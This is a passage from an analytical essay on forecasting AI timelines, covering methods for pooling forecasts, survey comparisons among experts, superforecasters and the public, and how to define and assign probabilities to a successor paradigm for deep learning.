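The **median** is the middle answer, 20%.

The **geometric mean of odds** first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.270, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.270/1.270, or 21.3%.

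The mean is right if one of the three has the correct view and nobody can tell which, because each view then has a one-in-three chance of being correct and the overall probability is the average. The median is better for large surveys, where some people misread the question or answer carelessly. Changing the 60% to 99% would leave the median at 20% but raise the mean to 41%.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense when all the forecasters are careful and each knows something the others don't. It also gives the same result whether one pools the forecasts before or after an update on shared evidence. Suppose all three forecasters learn something that multiplies their odds by four, so that their probabilities become 17%, 50% and 86%. The geometric mean of odds gives 52% in either order. The simple mean gives 51% if the forecasters update first and 61% if one pools first.

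A single answer near 0% or 100% can dominate the geometric mean of odds. If the first forecaster said 0.01% instead of 5%, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 21% to 3%, while the mean would fall only to 27%. An answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, whatever the others say. The method is therefore a poor choice for a public survey.

Published forecasts combine people's predictions in different ways. AI Impacts takes the mean of people's probability curves, whereas the open survey about 2025 took the median of people's median predictions. Dates can't be averaged if someone answers "never", but AI Impacts' method can include that answer as a probability of zero in every year.

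Any pooled number hides how much the forecasters disagreed. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less. Someone who sees only the 60% might think the experts agreed on a moderate view.

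### What the groups now expect

All three groups answered the same questions in LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so their answers can be compared directly. The table gives the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first two rows are about METR's time horizon at 80% success.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
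|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |

The first row went out of date on 8 May, while the survey was still open, when METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The second row also looks late, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated 80% horizon of about 7 hours is already close to 8.

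Readers can easily misread the date of 2050 for AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date *if* that happens. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if one draws a straight line between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. (Multiplying medians from a group is only approximate, because different people supply them.)

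The definition also explains part of the twenty-year gap between an 8-hour horizon and AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Falling short in a single occupation would delay the date, however well AI did in the others.

LEAP's experts gave a conditional 25% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20% overall. That is far below the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The latter milestone requires a higher standard of performance, so the definitions don't obviously explain the gap. However, LEAP's question also requires a commercial product and majority agreement, which could add a few years. The AI Futures Project also had six more months of evidence, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress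 had roughly doubled in pace. Repeating the question in a new LEAP wave would show how much that evidence changed a broader group's forecasts.

### Whose judgment deserves weight

Experts understand the technology and may know what is coming. Staff at AI companies can use models months before the public sees them. But Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, and that their answers disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong. Standing in the field doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since neither years of experience nor citation counts significantly affected when survey respondents expected machines to do all tasks.

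Superforecasters have shown that they can estimate probabilities well from mixed evidence, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. Assuming slow change usually works on such questions, but it may serve them badly in a field where the main measures double every few months. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that progress would speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018–2024 into two years, while superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This suggests that much of their scepticism was about whether such AI would arrive soon, rather than what it would do.

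Experts have usually expected faster AI progress than superforecasters, but by spring 2026 this was no longer true on LEAP's capability questions. The superforecasters expected both the 8-hour horizon and AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. One reason may be that many of LEAP's experts are economists and policy researchers, who don't necessarily know more about AI models than a well-read generalist.

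The experts also disagree with each other. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. The company staff had better information, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join such companies, and staff often own shares in them. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate the effect of better information from the effect of who chooses to work there.

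Forecasters have interests too. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of when superforecasters expected AI to match them at forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for their views and that the full report was more cautious. Good Judgment may be right about the report, but it would lose business if customers believed that AI could replace its product. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Hardly any ten-year questions about AI have resolved, so it is unknown whether AI or human forecasters do as well on those.

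Short-term accuracy doesn't settle the argument either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean for real work. To choose between them, a forecaster needs questions about the next year or two on which the groups' predictions differ, such as how many paid projects AI will complete without help.

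Until such questions resolve, it is reasonable to give each group more weight on the part of the problem it knows best. Company researchers are the best source on what the next models will do, allowing for their enthusiasm. Generalists are probably better at judging how long laws, supply chains and industries will take to respond. Agreement between the groups should add only a little confidence, because nearly all of them now look at the same METR graph before they answer.

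## Defining a learning paradigm that does not exist yet

Researchers, superforecasters and traders can estimate the probability that a successor paradigm will arrive, meaning a way of building AI that would replace today's as the main source of progress. But someone has to write the question first. That requires describing an invention nobody has made, which is impossible according to a well-known philosophical argument.

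### The argument that nobody can predict new knowledge

Karl Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the steps of his argument.

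The argument depends mainly on its second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* supports that step with the argument that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict its own future knowledge. If someone could write down the learning algorithm of 2032 today, it would already exist in 2026.

Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point in *After Virtue* (1981). According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, he lists "radical conceptual innovation" as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, with the wheel as an example. Anyone who predicts the wheel in full has to describe a disc that turns on an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

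The usual reply is that people can forecast what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. A Stone Age forecaster could have said that within ten generations two people would move a load that then took ten people. Similarly, AI researchers in 2024 did not need to know the proof of a famous mathematical problem to forecast when AI would solve it. The date they gave was decades too late, but the question was clear.

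This reply is right, but forecasting by function makes a forecast less precise. An ox, a boat or a sledge on ice would also have met the Stone Age forecast. The forecaster couldn't have estimated a date by asking which parts of a cart people could already make, and would have had no reason to expect pulleys or gears. In AI, a forecast that some system will learn on the job by 2032 doesn't specify whether it will need more or fewer chips, or whether its developers will have abandoned today's methods or improved them.

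Extrapolation doesn't restore the lost precision. Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* makes a related distinction. It argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. Most of the abilities that would mark a new paradigm involve tasks AI can't do at all.

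A weaker form of Popper's problem also affects probabilistic forecasts. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that updating probabilities on evidence works only if the true hypothesis is among those the forecaster is considering, and suspects that in AI it often isn't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years without foreseeing large language models. A question about a successor paradigm therefore needs criteria that could cover a method no forecaster has considered. Despite this problem, Sempere prefers forecasting to alternatives such as scenario planning, which may rely even more on the assumption that the planner knows roughly what is coming.

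### What "paradigm" means

The historian Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, scientists in a field rely on a paradigm to judge which problems are worth solving and what a good solution looks like. Most research fills in details within a paradigm. Now and then, scientists accumulate problems that the paradigm can't handle, and they replace it in a scientific revolution.

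Critics soon complained that Kuhn used the word "paradigm" too loosely, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted at least 21 senses of it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn later separated two main senses. One is everything that members of a field share, including theories, values and techniques. The other is an exemplar, a single achievement that others copy.

People who write about AI use "paradigm" loosely, for deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), for one network design, or for a stage of training. Deep learning is a paradigm in Kuhn's broad sense, because it changed what researchers studied and how they judged results. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is closer to a paradigm in his narrow sense, an exemplar that later work is modeled on. A forecast that "a new paradigm will arrive by 2032" could be nearly certain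 to come true in the narrow sense and unlikely to in the broad one.

Describing an advance by its size doesn't help much unless someone also says how to measure that size. In 2020, members of an online forum estimated how many more insights on the level of deep learning it would take to reach AGI, but they hadn't agreed on what counted as one. One reader then asked what the others had counted, and suggested that replacing backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, would qualify but that fixing networks' vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs would not.

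### Five ways to write the criteria

A question writer can describe a successor in at least five ways:

- **Exclusion** says what the new method is not: "Will the most capable AI system of 2032 be something other than deep learning?"
- **Mechanism** names a working part: "Will the most capable system of 2032 keep changing its own weights while people use it?"
- **Ability** names something the system must do: "Will an AI system learn continually from experience, as a new employee does?"
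- **Effect** looks for a change in a measured trend: "Will the doubling time of METR's time horizon halve within a year of a new method's release?"
- **Verdict** leaves the decision to experts: "Will most of a named panel say in 2037 that a new paradigm had arrived by 2032?"

One way to compare them is to imagine a question of each kind written shortly before a change that has already happened.

**From symbolic systems to deep learning.** Symbolic systems follow rules that people write by hand. In 2012 a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. An exclusion question asking when the leading systems would stop being symbolic would have resolved too early and for the wrong reason. In translation, for example, statistical systems, which were neither symbolic nor deep learning, had led for a decade before neural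 networks caught up, according to Naskrecki's *Attention & Transformers*.

A mechanism question would have worked well, but only because researchers had been training multi-layer networks since the 1980s, so the writer would have had to identify an existing successor rather than invent one. An effect question would have given different answers in different fields. The jump in image recognition was obvious. In translation, a trend line drawn in 2014 would have shown nothing remarkable, because the first purely neural system to pass the statistical one did so by combining five networks and scored only 34.8 against 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

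A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention, which lets each word draw directly on the others. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, so a writer in 2016 could have named the mechanism. A question that defined the new paradigm by excluding recurrent networks would also have resolved Yes. But the transformer's first results were better translations, with a gain of about two BLEU points on English to German, and translation wasn't a new ability. The abilities that made transformers famous came years later, after companies had built much larger models.

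**From text training to reasoning models.** In 2024 developers began releasing reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning. An exclusion question resolves No, because these models still start with training on text and most of them are transformers. A mechanism question about reinforcement learning is hard to resolve, because developers had used it to make chatbots more helpful since at least 2022 and the answer depends on how large a role it must play. An ability question resolves Yes if the writer chose something like hard contest mathematics. An effect question also resolves Yes, because Epoch AI found a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast.

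| Criterion | Symbolic systems to deep learning | Recurrent networks to transformers | Text training to reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion: leading systems no longer use the old method | Yes, but about ten years early in translation | Yes | No |
| Mechanism: a named part does most of the work | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Ability: systems do something that earlier ones could not | Yes | Not at first | Yes |
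| Effect: a measured trend jumps or steepens | Yes in vision, barely in translation | Not at first | Yes |
| Verdict: experts agree five years later | Yes | Split, depending on the sense of "paradigm" | Not due until 2029 |

Several of these cells are debatable, but the pattern is fairly robust. Only deep learning does well on every row. Transformers pass on exclusion and mechanism, which concern how people build AI, but at first fail on ability and effect, which concern what AI can do. Reasoning models do roughly the reverse. So which criterion to use should depend on why one is asking. A government preparing for more capable systems should ask about abilities or effects. Someone who wants to know whether today's models of compute and algorithms will still apply should ask about exclusion or mechanism.

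The table also makes the ability criterion look better than it is, because it assumes that the writer guessed the right ability. Learning continually from experience is a popular candidate today, but testing for it would have given No for all three changes, since deep networks, transformers and reasoning models normally have fixed weights after training.

The effect criterion has the opposite weakness, because things other than a new paradigm can steepen a trend. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace from late 2025, and METR attributed much of the speedup to AI's help with research, not to a new way of building models. The usual statistical test for a change of pace also often gives false alarms.

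A large effect is hard to define even for people who expect one. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs" (a type of recurrent network). That could mean a gain of two points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, or everything that companies have since built with transformers. A definition could instead require a single change that cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that this compute falls 2.8-fold a year, so a tenfold cut equals a little over two years of ordinary progress (2.8^2.24 ≈ 10). The threshold is arbitrary, but two people could at least agree on whether a method had met it.

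A panel's verdict adapts best to surprises, but it comes last. It also depends on who is on the panel. Kuhn argued that scientists on either side of a revolution often disagree about what counts as a good solution, so a panel trained in the old methods may be slow to recognise a new one. Barring people who work on the new method would remove those who understand it best.

### How broad questions hide a change

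The best-known exclusion question is Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on Metaculus, which had attracted 267 forecasters by October 2024. The median forecast was 95%, but the mean was 84.8% because a minority had serious doubts. If the more confident half averaged 97%, the other half averaged only about 73%.

The question resolves Yes if AGI is based on deep learning, so 95% does not mean near-certainty that AI needs no new paradigm. The transformer and the reasoning model are both deep learning, and neither would have changed the resolution. Two more changes of that size could happen before AGI without changing it, provided they were also deep learning.

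Manifold's narrower question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer*, stood at 44%. Combined with Barnett's 95%, that leaves a 51% chance that the first AGI will use deep learning but not a transformer. The platforms have different forecasters and the forecasts may date from different times, so 51% isn't a serious estimate. But the implied chance of "something new" is 5% if that means something other than deep learning, and 56% if it means something other than a transformer.

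### Where a transformer ends

Narrow questions need precise definitions. The Manifold market defines a transformer as a model in which attention passes most of the information between parts of the input. The definition includes "linear attention", a variant that needs less compute, so it may cover more models than intended.

In attention, the model compares a query vector q for the current word with a key vector k for each word so far, and uses the results to weight those words' value vectors v. In the simplest linear version, the weight is just the product of query and key, so the output for word t is

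Σ (q_t · k_i) v_i, summed over all words i up to t.

The same sum can be written as S_t q_t, where

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ.

S is a table of numbers that the model updates after every word and carries forward, as a recurrent network does, so the same calculation can be described as either a transformer or a recurrent network. Traders on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* had the same difficulty when they asked whether Mamba, a modern relative of the recurrent network, was a transformer.

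This boundary matters for a wager between two researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, which falls due on 1 January 2027. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the wager is on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks. One trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers. Only about one in eight of Jamba's layers uses attention, so it would fail a rule requiring attention in most layers, but it could still pass as "Transformer-like". Leading companies also rarely publish their models' full designs, so a judge may not be able to tell what kind of model has the best results.

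Forecasts of the outcome have differed more than the technology can explain. *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, a Metaculus question by Aldred and elifland, closely copies the wager. In October 2024, 13 people gave it 72%, and by November 2025 the forecast was 98% from 19 people. Manifold's market on the wager itself stood at 64% in April 2026. Manifold's term "transformer-like" is broader than Metaculus's "transformer", so its figure should have been higher. Low participation and play money are more likely explanations for the gap, although worries about how a hybrid would be judged may also have lowered Manifold's figure.

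One trader who had bet against transformers and then sold commented that they had come to believe research would mostly stop looking for new architectures and turn to better reinforcement learning. If so, the wager could resolve in the transformer's favour even though training had become the main source of progress, because its terms cover only the design of the network.

### Questions that no judge could settle

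Some question wordings fail because no judge will ever know the answer. In 2023 Sempere and three other forecasters compiled several hundred questions about AI for Open Philanthropy, and marked many of the most important ones as impossible or too difficult to resolve. They admitted that the line between these and the other questions was fairly arbitrary, but their notes describe problems that a question about paradigms can also have.

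One forecasting question concerns the share of leading companies that will monitor their models for a certain kind of deception. According to its notes, companies may not make their precautions public. Mechanism criteria have the same problem whenever a company keeps its methods secret.

Another question is how much of the risk of an AI takeover will come from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. A resolution council could rule on it, but according to the notes, the council might know no more than the forecasters. Its verdict on a paradigm is worth waiting for only if it will by then have seen evidence that forecasters lack, such as several years of results.

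A question about whether AI will have invented a promising idea for making AI safe is difficult in a different way, because judges would have to decide both what is "promising" and who deserves the credit. They would face the same two decisions if a new learning method grew out of an old one.

The same list includes questions about new methods but rates them as less important. One asks whether gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that nearly all deep learning uses, will train the first AI able to learn any intellectual task as well as a typical college-educated adult. Gradient descent is such a broad category that this test would miss every change since 2012. Another asks whether the "next big thing" in machine learning will be a scaled-up version of an existing design, and suggests defining it by 1,000 citations within a year and gains of more than 5% on several benchmarks.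 Those numbers are easy to check, but popular papers often pass such thresholds without founding a paradigm, and a method that a company keeps secret will get no citations.

Other question writers have avoided defining the boundary by leaving the decision to people. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the parts a "transformer-like" model must have, then lets the market's creator alone decide which model is most capable. This will produce an answer, but traders have to forecast that person's judgment as well as the technology. Another Manifold market, on whether transformers are the last technology needed for AGI, depends on what leading researchers and companies publish about which innovations were "essential". Their statements may conflict, and some of these researchers and companies will have invented the innovations they are judging.

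### A model question

Using an ability test, an exclusion and a panel together covers some of the gaps each would leave on its own. The ability test shows that something important has changed, the exclusion separates a new method from a better version of an old one, and the panel handles cases the question writer didn't foresee. The question could read: "By 31 December 2032, will an AI system have learned unfamiliar jobs from experience as well as people do, using a method outside the 2026 recipe?"

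- **Ability:** A named testing organisation places the system in 20 remote jobs at workplaces that have never published their procedures. Three experienced professionals who are new to the workplace also start each job. After 60 working days, they all do the same new assignments, and graders compare the results without knowing who did which. The system must match the median newcomer in at least 15 jobs.
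- **Control:** In those same 15 jobs, it must also clearly beat a fresh copy of itself that has all its notes and files from the 60 days. A system that was already excellent on the first day, or that merely keeps good notes, will fail this test.
- **Exclusion:** The improvement must not come mainly from pre-training, further training on examples or reinforcement learning, as a technical description fixed on 31 December 2026 defines them. An ordinary model that its developer retrains every night doesn't count.
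- **Panel:** Five named researchers with no financial interest in AI companies inspect the system in confidence. They decide only whether it meets the exclusion, and at least four must agree. They vote a year after the test, when they will know more about how the method works. If the developer refuses access, they annul the question.
- **Precedents:** Before forecasting opens, the panel publishes how it would have applied an equivalent exclusion to deep learning, transformers and reasoning models.

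The precedents are the easiest part to produce and probably the most valuable. If the panel says that reasoning models would have counted as a new method in 2024, forecasters know that it defines the term broadly.

A Yes needs several things to happen, so its probability will be low even if each of them is fairly likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some system passes the ability test and the control, a 40% chance that such a system really uses a new method, and an 80% chance that at least four panelists recognise this. Ignoring annulments and mistaken votes in favour, the chance of a Yes is

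0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16%.

Someone who saw only the 16% might conclude that little will change by 2032, even though the forecaster sees even odds of an AI that learns jobs as people do. Forecasters should therefore publish the probability of each part as well as the product. Sempere recommends a related approach from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. The index captures a vague idea better than any one question, but it costs more, and forecasters can find near-identical questions dull.

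The remaining weakness is that the question counts a successor only if it is better at learning on the job. A successor could completely displace today's methods because it needs a thousandth of the data, or because it can discover physical laws that present systems can't, and the question would still resolve No. Adding other abilities to the criteria would cover more of these cases, but the writer can add only abilities that someone has already thought of.

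## Allowing for a new paradigm in a forecast

Once forecasters have decided what counts as a successor paradigm, they need to estimate how likely one is to arrive within the forecast period and how much it would change the forecast. They usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar changes have happened.

### Counting past changes

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmarks on the road to modern language models: neural networks (1950s), multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024). Dividing the number of landmarks by the number of years gives a rough yearly chance p. If that chance stays constant, the probability of at least one more landmark within n years is

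1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Landmarks counted | Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three, since 1950 | 3.9% | 18% | 33% |
| The first four, since 1950 | 5.3% | 24% | 42% |
| All six, since 1950 | 7.9% | 34% | 56% |
| The last three, since 2010 | 19% | 65% | 87% |

The five-year figure ranges from 18% to 65%, although every row uses the same history, because the rows differ in how big a change must be to count. The top row requires one as big as deep learning, while the bottom row accepts one the size of reasoning models. A yearly chance of 5%, close to the second row, is a reasonable round number for a change as big as the transformer. It gives about 23% over five years (1 − 0.95⁵) and 40% over ten.

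The list is also a weak sample. It includes only steps that led to language models, so it leaves out advances in other branches of AI, such as the reinforcement learning that beat the best Go players. Recent landmarks may look more numerous because people remember them better.

A constant chance also ignores how long the field has already waited. Alexander instead uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of a change within the next t years is

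t / (T + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so this rule gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning is 16 years old, so the odds are even within 16 years and 25% within about five. Alexander argues that these waits are short enough that even someone who thinks general AI needs another breakthrough of that size can't dismiss the possibility of getting it by the early 2030s.

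However, the rule bases its forecast on a single date, when the latest paradigm began. If reasoning models count as that paradigm, T is only two years, and there is a 25% chance of another paradigm within eight months. Alexander thinks the waits are probably shorter than Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast and AI will increasingly help them. The easiest ideas may already have been found, which would lengthen the waits, but he expects growth in the field to make up for that.

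### Successive S-curves

A technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. If another technology takes over before progress slows much, the combined record can look like one steady trend. In computing, the standard example, the cost of a calculation kept falling as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits.

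Alexander expects AI to follow this pattern. Language models still improve with more computing power, so leading companies have little reason to gamble on anything else. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then continued progress from the same level at the same rate. He therefore advises even people who think language models will fall short of general AI to extrapolate the present trend.

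This is a good argument against assuming that a wall would last for decades, but it overstates how certain the timing is. People forget the cases in which no new technology took over from the old one. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers, but today's cruise at about the same speed as those of the 1960s.

### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, has also looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. It measures a jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to make the same gain. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention put it 30 units above the trend, the jump would be worth 15 years. AI Impacts calls a jump worth at least ten years a "substantial" discontinuity and one worth at least a hundred a "large" discontinuity.

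*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly represented more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Of the 38 trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 had a large one.

AI Impacts (2015) offers its 39% rate of hundred-year leaps only as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends, because the researchers mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain such a leap. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum post, arrived at a rate of 32% from a separate list. One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that the cases on both lists suggested a rate of 42%, but that the true rate was probably much lower because some cases were whole categories, such as robotics, which contain many technologies that never jumped.

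The study is more informative about the size of a change than about whether one will come. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 13 points a year, so even a jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 130 points. That is about three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2. Neither transformers nor reasoning models produced a jump close to that size. The rarity of discontinuities is therefore evidence against an overnight leap, but hardly any evidence against a new paradigm.

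AI Impacts also treats the first appearance of an ability separately, because every measure that starts at zero must rise above zero at some point. A successor could appear this way, for instance as the first system that learns a job by doing it. The group reviews arguments that general AI might be an exception to the low base rate. One is that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids although little evolutionary time separates them, which suggests that a small change in design can have enormous effects. But much of the human advantage came from accumulated culture, which today's models already learn from.

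### Candidate successors and their backers

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of language models. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI. AMI is building world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every detail.

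LeCun repeated his case in Seoul in October 2026, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He accepts that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, which he describes as predictable sequences, but argues that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. This is good evidence of a gap in physical skill, but it is less relevant to forecasts that define general AI by work done on a computer. LeCun could be right about driving, and general AI as those forecasts define it could still arrive without a successor to language models.

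Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that language models imitate what people have written, have no real goals, and don't learn from the results of their own actions once training ends. He expects agents that learn continually from experience to overtake them. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that methods able to exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. People often cite it in favour of scaling language models, but Sutton thinks it may count against them because they depend so heavily on human text.

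In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people, needing many more examples and failing in odd ways on cases unlike those examples. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Outsiders can assess his claim about generalisation, but he gave too few details of his own approach for them to judge it.

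Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", which would use learning methods similar to the human brain's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance picture a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He adds that many of them say the methods could change but answer every other question as if they won't. By early 2026 Byrnes had stopped predicting a "plateau", because language models might keep improving in some respects, as chess programs do. He still expected them to struggle with subjects that no person had explored and no company had bought training data for.

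One objection to Byrnes is that a company could train each new model on what a million copies of the previous one had learned. He replies that the models would also learn their own mistakes and build further mistakes on them. That problem seems less serious where experiments or proofs can filter out the errors. Another critic, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that developers could combine a brain-like method with language models, which would make the transition more gradual.

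Others want to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for this. These proposals can overlap, since one system could learn from experience, contain a world model and use explicit rules. Adding up a separate probability for each proposal would therefore overstate the chance of a successor to the current paradigm.

### The case for extending present methods

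*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the opposing view, that scaling up the current paradigm enough, with incremental improvements, will produce general AI. The main evidence is that performance has improved with remarkable consistency as developers used more computing power and data. Alexander's record of landmarks also shows that developers can add a great deal to the current paradigm, such as step-by-step reasoning, without replacing it.

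*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), takes a position between this view and LeCun's. It reports a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI. But it counts most of what is missing, including continual learning and much longer working memory, as an evolution of the present paradigm, because large groups already work on these problems using frontier-scale models. It reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as new hardware that imitates neurons or training by reinforcement learning from the start. Under this definition, Sutton could be right that models must learn from experience, and that would still not require a paradigm shift.

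Genewein and colleagues also observe that most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. That makes steady extension more plausible, though efficiency at known tasks doesn't show that the same methods can master new ones. *Position* (2026) proposes another kind of extension, arguing that enlarging a single model brings diminishing returns and that systems of agents offer a better path to general AI.

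Company leaders have been more optimistic. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that the milestone could come as early as 2026. Fortune notes that such predictions help justify enormous spending on computing. LeCun also has a financial incentive, on the order of a billion dollars, to predict the opposite, so it is better to compare the arguments than the incentives.

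### What surveyed researchers think

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that there were 475 participants, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Most also thought that human-level reasoning would need a heavy dose of symbolic AI, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

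Respondents could choose which subjects to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) warns of self-selection in its chapter on AI with physical bodies, where only 31% of respondents took part. If a similar share answered the AGI question, the 76% comes from about 150 people. Whether those people were typical is a bigger concern than the sampling error, which would be only three or four percentage points.

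The question's wording is easier to misunderstand than the numbers. A respondent who expected today's models plus continual learning to reach AGI could reasonably have answered "unlikely", because adding a new ability is more than scaling. The 76% is therefore compatible with the 95% forecast on Metaculus that the first AGI will use deep learning. The question also set no date, and doubting that scaling will succeed doesn't imply that AGI is far away.

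Later evidence comes from a much smaller group, the 12 experts on Stanford's AI100 panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Constantin reports that the panel found in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for frontier models cost too much. The panel expects future progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Developers were already pursuing all three, so the panel's view supports a change of emphasis more than a new paradigm. The panel also answered a different question from the AAAI's respondents, so its view can't show how their opinions have changed.

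### Early signs

A new method is promising if it gains more from each increase in computing power than present methods do. Suppose that a language model scores 120 on an index and a new kind of system, trained with the same small amount of computing power, scores 105. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to the first score and 15 to the second, the gap shrinks by 5 points each time, and the two systems draw level after a thousandfold increase. Comparing them only at the starting amount would wrongly suggest that the new method had failed.

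Extending the lines a thousandfold is risky. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, and many methods that look good in small experiments stop improving in larger ones. A steeper slope across several model sizes, on tests the inventors didn't choose, would be convincing.

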